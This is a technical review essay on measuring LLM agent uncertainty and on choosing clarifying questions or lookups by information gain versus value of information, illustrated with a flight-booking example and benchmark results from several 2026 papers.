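With the gate, the total also excludes the agent's indecision about which question to ask. An agent that is equally willing to ask about the date or the budget first has 1 bit of action uncertainty. The original formula would add that bit to the total, making the run look riskier even though the indecision is harmless. Indecision between two equally good flights is also harmless, but the gated formula still counts it.

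### The two bounds

Oh and colleagues give the smallest and largest values the gated total can take, in a result they call Lemma 1. It uses entropy H for the uncertainties and mutual information I for the information gain:

Ũ ≥ H(E₀, O₀) − Σ I(Oₜ; O₀ | Eₜ∖O₀) + H(A_T | E_T₋₁, O_T₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T − 1

Ũ ≤ H(E₀, O₀) + Σ H(Aₜ, Oₜ | Eₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

The total is lowest if every turn before the last is interactive and evidential, and highest if none is. The last action counts as non-interactive in the model because it ends the task. Oh and colleagues assume that any response to it is fully predictable, so that turn contributes only the entropy of the action itself.

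Suppose the opening has an entropy of 3 bits and the task takes two turns. The question and its answer have a joint entropy of 1.5 bits, the answer provides 1 bit of information, and the final booking has an entropy of 0.2 bits. The lower bound is 3 − 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 bits and the upper bound is 3 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 4.7 bits.

Oh and colleagues do not say whether the total can become negative, but on average it can't. Each mutual information term measures only what earlier turns had not revealed about the opening message, so the terms can't add up to more than the entropy of that message, however many questions the agent asks.

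Neither bound involves the chance that the task will fail, so Lemma 1 doesn't show that the gated total is lower for successful runs than for failed ones.

### What can fall

The formulas have further problems that Oh and colleagues do not discuss. The most basic is that the total combines two different quantities.

One is the entropy of the record, meaning everything the agent and its surroundings have done so far. If R is the record and N is the next entry, then

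H(R, N) = H(R) + H(N | R)

and the last term is never negative. A longer record has at least as many possible versions as a shorter one, so its entropy can't fall. The original formula correctly describes this quantity.

The other is the entropy of something fixed that the agent wants to know, such as the customer's goal G. As the agent learns more, H(G | R) can fall, and on average it never rises. When the customer answers "Maine", the record gains an entry that was hard to predict, and the uncertainty about her destination disappears. If the two cities were equally likely, each change is 1 bit.

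The gated total starts with the entropy of the opening of the record, adds the entropy of some new entries, and subtracts the information gained from others. The result is the entropy of neither the record nor the goal, so a total of, say, 2.2 bits has no clear meaning.

The gated total is a lower bound on the original one, as Oh and colleagues say, but this provides little support for the gate. On interactive turns, the gate replaces the uncertainty of the action and observation, which can't be negative, with minus the mutual information, which can't be positive, so the total can't increase. Subtracting a random positive number on those turns would also give a lower bound.

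The size of the added terms is a practical problem too. If an agent writes a 200-token plan with an average negative log probability of 0.3 bits per token, the plan adds 60 bits to the total, mostly because there are many ways to word it. The customer's answer subtracts at most 1 bit for identifying the city. Averaging over tokens, as Oh and colleagues did in their pilot, reduces the plan's contribution to 0.3 bits. But the formula would then combine the average uncertainty of one token with the information in a complete reply.

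### Information about what?

The gate measures information about the opening message, which the agent has already read. But the agent needs to find out what the customer wants.

Suppose customers who want Oregon and customers who want Maine write the same opening message, "Book me a flight to Portland." The agent asks, "Which Portland do you mean?" Someone who saw this question but not the opening message could already tell that the message mentioned Portland. They would learn nothing more about the message from the reply "Maine," so the information gain is zero, even though the reply identifies the destination.

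A pointless question can lower the total by more than a useful one. Suppose the airline flies to four equally popular cities, and an agent asks "Where would you like to fly?" when the customer has just told it. Her reply would give 2 bits of information about her destination to someone who hadn't seen her opening message. The gate would therefore subtract 2 bits from the total, although the agent learned nothing.

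The same problem arises with preferences that can't be inferred from the opening message. If half of all customers want an aisle seat, and those customers write the same opening messages as everyone else, then asking about the seat doesn't reduce the calculated uncertainty. A search that shows whether any seats are left doesn't reduce it either, because availability is unrelated to how the customer worded her request.

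The opening term U(E₀, O₀) has a related problem. If U is entropy, the term averages over all the messages customers might send, so it is the same for a clear request as for an ambiguous one. If U is negative log probability, the term measures how unusual the message is, so a clear request in odd wording would have a higher value than a common but ambiguous one.

Oh and colleagues may intend the opening message as a stand-in for the customer's goal. Using the goal directly, and keeping the opening message in the record, gives a simpler formula:

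H(G | record at the end) = H(G | opening) − Σ I(Oₜ; G | Eₜ), summed over all turns

This holds on average, provided the agent chooses its actions based only on what is in the record. The careful booking agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the city and has none after the customer answers. The careless agent still has 1 bit when it books. Asking where the customer wants to fly does not reduce uncertainty if the opening message already contains the answer.

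The drawback is that someone has to decide what G includes. If it covers only the city, asking about seats still doesn't lower the agent's uncertainty. If it covers every preference the customer might have, the agent could keep lowering its uncertainty by asking about things that don't affect the booking. The decision-based definition of Bickford Smith and colleagues helps because it counts only what would change the expected loss. The agent also needs a list of possible goals, and leaving one out can cause the same error as a clarifier that omits Portland, Maine.

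### When an answer makes the agent less sure

Even when the agent is uncertain about the right unknown, its uncertainty falls only on average, as with the lookup of a customer's last trip. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 90% to Oregon and 10% to Maine, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. It asks the customer, but her reply is only 90% reliable, perhaps because she is booking for a colleague and sometimes misremembers his destination.

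She will say "Oregon" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she does, the probability that the trip is to Oregon rises to 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%. She will say "Maine" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Half of that comes from correct replies about trips to Maine and half from mistaken replies about trips to Oregon, so hearing "Maine" leaves the agent at 50/50.

| Reply | Chance of this reply | Belief in Oregon afterward | Entropy afterward | Change in entropy |
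|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oregon" | 82% | 98.8% | 0.10 bits | −0.37 bits |
| "Maine" | 18% | 50% | 1.00 bit | +0.53 bits |
| Average over replies | | | 0.26 bits | −0.21 bits |

Asking the question reduces the agent's uncertainty by 0.21 bits on average, but 18% of replies more than double that uncertainty. The increase is appropriate because only half of the customers who reply "Maine" want Oregon, so an agent that remained 90% sure of Oregon after that reply would be overconfident.

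A gate that used mutual information about the goal would subtract 0.21 bits whatever the reply. After "Maine", its total uncertainty would fall just when the agent had most reason to check again. A guardrail deciding whether the agent may book should therefore use the entropy after the actual reply, which is 1 bit for "Maine". The 0.21 bits are useful earlier, when the agent is deciding whether the question is worth asking.

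Oh and colleagues also suggest that a coding agent could treat rising uncertainty after an action as a signal to undo it or try another branch. That makes sense if the action caused the problem, as when a code change breaks a program's tests. But discarding the reply "Maine" and returning to 90% confidence would be a mistake. A second, independent reply would be more useful. If that reply were also "Maine", the agent would be 90% sure of Maine.

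In the example, the reply has a total entropy of 0.68 bits, of which 0.21 bits are information about the destination and 0.47 bits come from the customer's unreliability. The original formula would add all 0.68 bits, while a gate based on the goal would subtract the 0.21 bits and ignore the 0.47. With this gate, a completely unreliable reply would contribute zero, so an agent could ask ten useless questions without affecting its score.

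### Averages and single replies

The gate can use pointwise mutual information instead of mutual information. The pointwise version measures the information in the particular reply that arrived, so it seems better suited to scoring a single run, but it can be negative.

Suppose that half of all customers choose business class when the agent asks about the cabin, but only 10% do if their opening message asked for the cheapest fare. One customer asks for the cheapest fare and then chooses business class. The pointwise information between her reply and her opening message is log₂(0.10/0.50), or −2.32 bits. Subtracting this negative value raises the total by 2.32 bits, even though she gave a clear answer to a sensible question.

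An interactive and evidential turn therefore no longer always lowers the total. The argument that the gate always gives a lower bound also needs changing, because it relied on the subtracted term never being negative. The bound still holds if all the probabilities come from the same consistent distribution. In this example, the reply's negative log probability is log₂(1/0.10), or 3.32 bits, so the original formula would add even more than the gate does.

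A real system would probably estimate the two quantities separately. Suppose one model estimates the uncertainty of the reply at 1 bit, while another estimates the pointwise information at −2.32 bits. If the agent was nearly certain to ask the question, the original formula adds about 1 bit and the gate adds 2.32, so the gated total is no longer a lower bound. Lemma 1 avoids this problem by using entropy and mutual information, but these are averages and don't describe a single run.

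Oh and colleagues also do not explain how to average over runs in which the same turn belongs to different classes. Before an agent acts, it might have an 80% chance of asking a question and a 20% chance of booking immediately. The entropy of its action covers both possibilities, but the gate depends on which one occurred. Lemma 1 treats the class of each turn as settled.

### Estimating the terms

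Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the terms would be hard to estimate. Existing scores can stand in for the action uncertainty. To estimate the uncertainty of the opening request and the observations, they suggest repeating the interaction where possible or consulting stored data from similar tasks, as alternatives to an additional model that predicts users and tools.

Oh and colleagues call estimating mutual information notoriously difficult. Training a neural network to estimate it has become practical for complex data such as text. But these networks learn from many pairs of examples, and a single conversation provides only one opening message and one reply per turn. A company with thousands of similar conversations could train such an estimator more easily than one deploying an agent for a new task. A language model can also be prompted for an estimate, but they caution that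 this approach doesn't yet have a solid theoretical foundation.

They also sketch a version that adds up certainty instead of uncertainty. One measure of certainty is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.82 for a 90/10 belief and 0.5 for a 50/50 belief. In the example of the unreliable reply, certainty rises on average from 0.82 to 0.89 but falls to 0.5 if the customer says "Maine". So with this measure too, a single reply can lower certainty even though replies raise it on average. The change also creates a new problem, because the measure for two independent events is the product of their separate values, not the sum, so adding it up over turns has no obvious justification.

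### Thinking and testing as ways to learn

Thinking can reduce an agent's uncertainty, although the gate treats it as a source of uncertainty. Suppose an agent has found three flights for one trip, costing $180, $120 and $95, and the customer's limit is $400. Before adding the fares, it may be unsure whether the trip fits the budget. Once it adds them and gets $395, it knows that the trip fits, without having asked anyone or called a tool.

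Standard information theory can't account for this kind of learning. The three fares determine their sum, so the entropy of the sum given the fares is zero even before the agent adds them up. Entropy measures the uncertainty a perfect reasoner would still have, but a language model has to calculate the sum and may get it wrong.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, borrow the broader category of "epistemic action" from cognitive science. An epistemic action improves the basis of a later choice, such as turning an object over to see its other side. They distinguish acquiring missing evidence, transforming available evidence, and probing a system to make it respond in a revealing way. They note that necessary evidence may be present but in a form that hides what matters. Adding the three fares transforms the evidence in this sense, but the gate would count it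 against the agent.

The gate has a similar problem with probing. Oh and colleagues classify turning on a phone's Wi-Fi as a state-changing action, so it raises the total. But the action can also provide information. An agent might turn on the Wi-Fi to test why a phone can't load web pages. If the pages then load, the fault is probably in the mobile connection.

Oh and colleagues have a reason to be suspicious of thinking, since reasoning can make an agent more confident without making it more accurate. If the uncertainty total fell after every thought, it would fall even when the agent had only become more confident in a mistake. A better rule might lower the total only when an independent check supports the result, and for the three fares a calculator would be enough.

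In discussing robots, Oh and colleagues write that state-changing actions increase commitment and risk. A booking does this by making a mistake more serious, but it doesn't make the agent less sure which city the customer wants. If the airline returns a confirmation, the agent becomes more certain that a seat was available. A single total that rises with both uncertainty and the seriousness of a mistake can't show whether the agent should ask another question or take more care with an action it can't undo.

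### Belief tracking

There is an older model in which uncertainty rises and falls without any need to sort actions into classes. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, an agent can't see the state of the world directly. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. If b(s) is the current probability of state s, and the agent takes action a and observes o, the new probability of state s′ is

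b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over s

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to sum to one. The sum on the right predicts how the world may have changed. The factor before it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely.

Suppose an agent has confirmed that a seat is free, and there is a 10% chance that someone else buys it while the customer decides. The prediction step lowers the agent's belief that the seat is free from 100% to 90%, so the entropy rises from 0 to 0.47 bits before the agent observes anything new. The agent then checks a database that is right 90% of the time, and it returns "free". The same calculation as for the customer who said "Oregon" raises the probability that the seat is free to 98.8%.

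One equation covers every class of action in this model. A booking attempt can change the database and also reveal, through an error message, that the flight is full. Testing the phone's Wi-Fi works the same way. Asking a question doesn't change the agent's belief if the answer was already certain. Thinking doesn't reduce uncertainty in this model, however, because the model assumes that the agent updates its belief perfectly.

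Oh and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to POMDPs but list several differences. A language model agent's belief is only implicit in its memory. Its actions and observations are pieces of text, so there are far too many possible ones to list. Their work is also mostly about the agent's uncertainty, while POMDPs are mostly about uncertainty in the environment.

The practical objections are serious, because nobody can write down the probability of every possible reply from every possible customer. An agent could track only a few important unknowns, such as the city, the date and whether a seat is free, instead of the whole state of the world. The observation probabilities would still be rough estimates, and treating a tool or user as more reliable than it is would make the agent overconfident. The last distinction is less convincing, because a belief in a POMDP is the agent's uncertainty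 about its environment, and the hidden state can include the customer's goal.

### Updating a list of possible answers

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method close to belief tracking, though in a simpler setting than a customer service task. It studies what happens when one agent passes a tentative answer to another. Adding a confidence score to the answer isn't enough, because the score doesn't include the alternatives the next agent would need to revise it.

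LProp therefore passes on a list of candidate answers. Each has a weight, which works as a probability, and a set of numbers derived from the model's hidden states. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network adjusts the weights. In the simplest version, the new weight of candidate i is

wᵢ ∝ bᵢ × exp(ρᵢ)

where bᵢ is the inherited weight and ρᵢ is an adjustment for the new evidence. If ρᵢ were the natural logarithm of the probability of the evidence under candidate i, this would be Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. With weights of 0.9 for Oregon and 0.1 for Maine, a 90% reliable reply of "Maine" would again give 50/50. LProp learns the adjustment from examples with known answers, so nobody has to specify how probable each piece of evidence is.

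The uncertainty is one minus the weight of the leading candidate. It can rise or fall as evidence changes the weights. The model has no separate rule that certain actions must reduce it.

Shi and colleagues tested LProp on four question-answering datasets with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. One agent formed candidate answers from private evidence, and another received those answers along with new public evidence. They compared LProp with SAUP, UProp, TRACER and AUQ. TRACER combines step uncertainty with signs such as repetition, and AUQ stores explanations of the agent's doubts and prompts it to reflect on them. The table shows LProp's result and the best result among the other four methods for three of the eight combinations of dataset and model. BoolQ, like StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions. F1 measures how closely the answers match the reference answers.

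| Dataset and model | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, LProp | F1, best other method | F1, LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Qwen3-8B | 0.704 | 0.796 | 0.787 | 0.831 |
| BoolQ, Mistral-7B | 0.579 | 0.766 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.601 | 0.687 | 0.675 | 0.725 |

LProp had the highest AUROC and F1 in all eight combinations and used the fewest tokens on average. Shi and colleagues also compared it with versions that received only the probabilities of the candidate answers. Information from the hidden states helped LProp correct more errors than these versions did.

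The AUROC figures partly reflect differences in the answers being scored, because LProp changes some answers as well as scoring them. In a separate test, every method scored the same fixed answers. An estimator that predicts from the model's hidden states whether an answer is wrong again did best in all three combinations of dataset and model.

The estimator's update has the same form as belief tracking. It keeps a probability distribution over several levels of risk, predicts how the distribution will change at the next step, adjusts it for what the model did, and rescales the result so the probabilities sum to one. Its hidden state is the risk that a particular answer is wrong, not the state of the world.

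These experiments support the idea that an agent should revise its beliefs as evidence arrives, but they don't test the gate. The evidence came from the experimental setup, so the agents didn't have to choose whether to ask a question, search or act. LProp also keeps the list of candidates fixed. It can reserve some probability for answers outside the list, but later evidence can't add one of them to it. If the first agent considered only Oregon and Maine, evidence for Portland, Texas, could reduce confidence in both but couldn't add Texas to the list.

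Testing the gate directly would require tasks in which the evaluator knows what the customer left out. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a suitable setup. At every step, the agent reports several uncertainty scores along with its reasoning and action, and the scores stay in its context for later steps. Each run has a success or failure label, and tasks from benchmarks designed to require clarification also have a label for whether the goal was underspecified. Evaluators could use these labels to check whether the gate subtracts more for questions about underspecified goals than for questions about complete ones. They should also compare the gate with a simple count of questions and lookups, since the gate uses the type of each action and might predict success from that alone.

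## Choosing which question to ask or fact to look up

An agent that keeps a probability for each thing the customer might want can estimate how useful a question will be before asking it. Statisticians have chosen experiments this way since the 1950s. The calculation requires a list of possible goals, the probability of each answer, and a measure of how bad a mistake would be. Researchers now get most of these from language models.

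### The calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the procedure as an algorithm. For a flight booking, it works as follows:

1. List what the customer might want. For a tool call, these are the possible values of the arguments (details the tool needs, such as the city, date and seat) that her request left out.
2. Give each possibility a probability. Dong and colleagues ask the language model to state these.
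3. For each action the agent could take now, average the loss over the possibilities. Note the lowest average.
4. Write several candidate questions. For each one, have the model predict how likely each answer would be under each possibility.
5. Imagine that each answer in turn has arrived. Update the probabilities, find the best action again and note its expected loss. Average these losses, giving likelier answers more weight.
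6. Subtract this average from the loss in step 3 to get the value of the question, then subtract the cost of asking.
7. Ask the question with the highest net value, and repeat from step 2 with the real answer. If no question has a positive net value, act.

Let b(θ) be the current probability that the customer wants θ, and L(θ, a) the loss from action a if she does. If b_y is the updated probability after answer y, the value of question q before subtracting its cost is

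Value(q) = minₐ Σ b(θ) L(θ, a) − Σ p(y | q) [minₐ Σ b_y(θ) L(θ, a)]

where the sums that contain L run over the possible goals and the other runs over the possible answers. Dong and colleagues use gains instead of losses, which leads to the same choices.

The formula also works for a lookup, with the tool's result in place of the customer's answer. Suppose a booking to the wrong Portland costs $100 to correct and the two cities are equally likely. A clear answer from the customer then saves $50 on average, and looking up her last trip saves $40. If a message costs her the equivalent of $2 in time and a lookup costs one cent, asking is better, with a net saving of $48 compared with $39.99. If she is asleep and waking her would cost the equivalent of $15, asking saves only $35, so the lookup is better. Waking her after the lookup would save only another $10, which is less than the $15 cost,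 so the agent should book without asking.

Dialogue researchers used this idea before large language models existed. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) applies it to an automated receptionist. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) trains a neural network to rank clarifying questions about a post by how much more complete their likely answers would make the post.

A related approach, Bayesian experimental design, usually measures entropy instead of loss in steps 3 and 5. It chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain, a criterion that *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by Lindley. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) applies it to language models by treating each question as an experiment and the answer as its outcome.

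### Information gain and expected loss

The two criteria can lead to different questions. Suppose the agent has done the lookup, so Oregon is now 90% likely. It also doesn't know whether the customer wants an aisle or a window seat, and a wrong seat would bother her as much as losing $2.

| | Seat | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 50/50 | 90/10 |
| Information from a clear answer | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
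| Cost of a mistake | $2 | $100 |
| Expected loss without asking | $1 | $10 |
| Loss avoided by asking | $1 | $10 |

The seat question has the higher information gain, but the destination question saves ten times as much. If each question costs $3, only the destination question is worth asking. An agent that could ask only one question and chose it by information gain would get the seat right but send one customer in ten to the wrong city.

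The $10 is also the expected value of perfect information about the destination. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) describes this as the amount a decision maker would pay for perfect information. No question about only the destination can be worth more than $10. Likewise, no question about the seat can be worth more than $1, so if questions cost $3, the agent can skip asking about the seat without simulating any answers.

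An answer can provide information that has no value for the decision. The customer who is booking for a colleague and names the right city 90% of the time provides 0.21 bits on average. If she says "Oregon", the agent books Oregon with an expected loss of $1.22. If she says "Maine", the cities are equally likely and either booking has an expected loss of $50. The average loss is 0.82 × $1.22 + 0.18 × $50 = $10, the same as without asking, because Oregon is at least as good a choice as Maine whatever she says.

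A second, independent reply can change this. Suppose the agent also asks the colleague's assistant, who is equally reliable, whenever the customer says "Maine", and books Maine only when both say "Maine". Its expected loss then falls to $2.80, a saving of $7.20. An algorithm that looks only one question ahead would never start this plan, because the first question has no value alone. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem for information gain, where an agent may have to make an uninformative query before it can make an informative one.

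*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier method that addresses this by simulating possible futures of the conversation. It rewards each future for the information gained and uses those rewards to score the questions the agent could ask now. The computation required grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With five candidate questions and two possible answers to each, there are 10 continuations after one question and 1,000 after three.

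### Testing the two criteria

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, directly compared two criteria for choosing questions. Their agent, REVOIR, chooses questions by how much the answers should improve the result. A second version, REIGN, represents its beliefs the same way but chooses by information gain.

They tested both on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with known interpretations. At each turn, a language model proposes five interpretations and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then writes five clarifying questions and simulates an answer to each under each interpretation, 25 answers in all. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and grades the final answer from 0 to 1.

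The table gives results with Llama 3.1 8B. The word budgets set how long a message can be before it is penalized. ReAct is a standard prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, without explicit probabilities.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| REIGN, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
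| REIGN, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| ReAct, 20 samples per turn | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR did better than REIGN at both budgets, and with the larger budget it asked far fewer questions. But its advantage over ordinary prompting was small. With a medium budget, REVOIR asked 4.0 questions and scored 0.544, almost the same as ReAct. Sampling ReAct 20 times gave the best score but took more computation.

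With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and the entropy rule were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. ReAct asked very few questions and was less accurate. Making it reason for longer didn't help much, and it hardly asked anything except at the lowest levels of reasoning effort. Weighing the result seems to save questions more reliably than it improves answers. The test may understate the difference, though, because every interpretation in CondAmbigQA matters equally, so it can't distinguish minor mistakes, such as the wrong seat, from serious ones, such as the wrong city.

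Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a version in which the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR counts the expected benefit of a correction as part of the value of acting, so it sometimes answers first and lets the user object. At its best setting with Llama 3.1 8B, it needed 3.6 questions and corrections to score 0.57, while REIGN needed 6.9 to score 0.58. A booking agent could do the same by showing the customer a proposed itinerary, as long as she sees it before the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket.

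In a second test, called ADAPT, an agent prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, so some of its advantage came from knowing what other users had wanted.

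### Changing the stakes and the cost of asking

Dong and colleagues varied the stakes in the game 20 Questions. In one version, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In another, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. The penalty for each question was the same in both. In an example they describe, the agent kept asking about the disease for several turns after a confidence-based rule would have stopped. The larger reward justified the extra questions.

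They compared this agent with others that asked a fixed number of questions, asked until their confidence passed a threshold, or never asked. They tried nine settings for these alternatives and report the best at each question penalty. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward on the two games combined, after subtracting question penalties.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
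|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking a question was small, the method beat alternatives tuned for each penalty, without any tuning itself. At the two largest penalties it did worse, and at 0.20 the agent would have done better never to ask. With accurate probabilities, asking shouldn't do worse than never asking on average, because the agent asks only when it expects to gain more than the penalty, so it probably overestimated what it would learn.

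One possible cause is that Dong and colleagues have the model restate its probabilities after each imagined answer instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule. In the example of the unreliable customer, a model that became certain of whichever city she named would value the question at $10, even though it is worth nothing.

Dong and colleagues also tested their method on flight recommendations and online shopping, and report that it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The agents chose from prepared closed-format questions, such as yes-or-no questions, so the results don't show how well the method works when agents write their own.

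### Missing arguments in tool calls

Possible goals are easier to list when the agent has to supply a tool's arguments. A booking tool, for example, specifies which arguments it needs and often which values it accepts. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses this information in a system called SAGE-Agent.

A language model proposes tool calls and marks the arguments it can't fill in. Each known argument gets a certainty of 1, and each unknown argument with n possible values gets 1/n. An unknown argument with unlimited possible values, such as free text, gets 0.0001. The certainty of the call is the product of these numbers. If the customer could want either of two cities and either of two seats, the certainty is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

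SAGE-Agent values a question by how much the answer is expected to raise the probability of the leading call. With the earlier probabilities of 90/10 for the city and 50/50 for the seat, the four possible calls have probabilities of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. Knowing the seat would raise the agent's chance of making the right call from 45% to 90%, for a value of 0.45. Knowing the city would raise it only to 50%, for a value of 0.05. The method would score the seat question much higher because its objective treats every incorrect call as equally bad. A developer could fix this by assigning a separate loss to errors in each argument.

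SAGE-Agent would rate the two questions equally because its 1/n rule gives both cities the same probability. The rule can't use the fact that most customers return to the same Portland.

To discourage repetition, SAGE-Agent subtracts 0.5 for each time it has already asked about an argument. The first question about each argument is free.

Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a benchmark that covers documents, vehicle controls, stock trading, travel and file management. They created some of the requests by taking a successful tool call, hiding up to three of its arguments, and having GPT-4o write a request that omitted them. The table shows the share of correct tool calls and the average number of questions on the ambiguous requests. All the methods could ask questions.

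| Method | Correct calls, GPT-4o | Questions, GPT-4o | Correct calls, Qwen2.5-14B | Questions, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 42.9% | 2.68 | 40.3% | 1.78 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 43.0% | 2.45 |
| ProCoT (prompted to anticipate ambiguity) | 54.3% | 2.07 | 52.5% | 1.89 |
| ReAct with argument details | 55.7% | 2.56 | 51.1% | 2.07 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 54.6% | 1.41 |

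Suri and colleagues report the improvement as 7% to 39% relative to the baselines with GPT-4o. Against the best baseline, it is 4 percentage points with GPT-4o and 2 with Qwen. Giving ReAct details of the arguments improved it by 13 points with GPT-4o, so that information, rather than any calculation, may account for much of the benefit. The reduction in questions is larger and more convincing, although SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o still asked an average of 1.08 questions on requests that already contained everything it needed, compared with at least 2.1 for the baselines.

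The certainty score can also be used as a training signal. Suri and colleagues trained small models on When2Call, a dataset that requires a model to choose between calling a tool, asking a question, answering directly and declining. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 45.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 62.9% when it was rewarded for asking when certainty was low and acting when it was high. They report the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do less well.

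### When the probabilities are unreliable

These calculations depend on the language model's probabilities. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) shows how they can fail in 20 Questions. Uncertainty should fall as the answers narrow down the object, but the entropy calculated from the model's probabilities barely changed. An agent that relies on such a measure can't distinguish useful questions from useless ones.

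Chan and colleagues replace entropy with the size of a prediction set. Their method uses examples with known answers to find a probability threshold such that the candidates above it include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The agent then asks the question that should leave the smallest set. A question that leaves four candidate animals on average is better than one that leaves seven. They justify this by proving that the average size of the set puts an upper limit on the entropy.

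Ideally, the 90% guarantee would hold for the particular conversation the agent is having. That would require enough examples with the same questions and answers, which are hard to collect because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length. Chan and colleagues therefore set one threshold for each conversation length, and the guarantee holds on average over conversations of that length.

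They report that in 20 Questions, the method predicts better than entropy-based methods while asking fewer questions. They describe its results in simulated medical interviews only as competitive with a direct single-turn prediction. The method also ignores the cost of a mistake. With a 90% target, the prediction set for the customer's destination could contain only Oregon, so the agent would have no reason to ask, even if a mistake could cost $100.

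Another approach is to train a model to produce better probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses one trained model for beliefs and another to simulate the outcomes of biology experiments. Experiments chosen with these models yielded about 2.5 times as much information as those chosen with the best prompted model, although the leading methods were statistically tied on one dataset.

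Developers can also train a model to ask good questions directly, so that it doesn't have to simulate answers every time. It is unclear how widely that skill transfers. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* reports that the skill transferred to new domains and to a different kind of information-gathering task. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which trained models on questions chosen by a Bayesian agent, found no transfer to tasks left out of training.

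### Incomplete tasks for coding and tool agents

Several 2026 benchmarks test agents on tasks with missing details, but they measure different skills. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* removes details from half of its tasks and checks whether the agent flags those tasks as ambiguous, so an agent can do well without knowing what to ask.

*Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) also tests what the agent asks. The agent has to express a business problem mathematically, but the description omits facts that would change the formulation. The benchmark scores whether the agent recovers these facts before it says it is ready to start.

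*SWE-Clar* (2026) uses 100 software projects based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The coding agent first questions a simulated client. Two copies of the agent then continue separately from that conversation, one writing the software and the other answering questions about the requirements. This helps distinguish an agent that never learned what the client wanted from one that knew but wrote faulty code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest implementation score, passing 67% of tasks. That score alone doesn't show how many failures would have been prevented by better questions.

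Some developers separate the decision to ask a question from the rest of the work. *Ask or Assume?* has one part of a multi-agent system look for missing details in coding tasks while another writes the code. *CLAIM* (2026) uses disagreement among several language models to decide whether to ask a question and which question to ask, but it covers only a single exchange. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains tool-using agents by rewarding questions that help identify the user's goal.

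### What the calculation leaves out

An agent can't calculate the value of learning about a goal it hasn't listed. If it considers only Portland, Oregon, questions about the city appear worthless because no answer it anticipates would change the booking. If it lists and offers only Oregon and Maine, a customer flying to Portland, Texas, has no correct option. An open question such as "Which Portland?" would let her name her destination. REVOIR can add interpretations to its list after each message, but it must still decide to ask first. Reserving some probability for "something else" would help. If that probability were 5% and a mistake cost $100, the agent would weigh an expected loss of at least $5 against the cost of asking.

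Overconfidence can also stop an agent from asking a useful question. An agent that gives Oregon a 99% probability when the true figure is 90% will value the destination question at $1 instead of $10, so it won't ask when asking costs $3.

Simulated users may make asking clarifying questions look more useful than it is in practice. In ClarifyBench, the simulated user's prompt contains the correct tool arguments and an instruction to answer the specific question. In CondAmbigQA, the simulated user receives the intended interpretation and a model question that identifies it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with their simulator on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but this doesn't show that real people would reply to clarifying questions as helpfully. They also report that REVOIR still worked when the simulated user paid little attention, but they call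 tests with real users an important next step.

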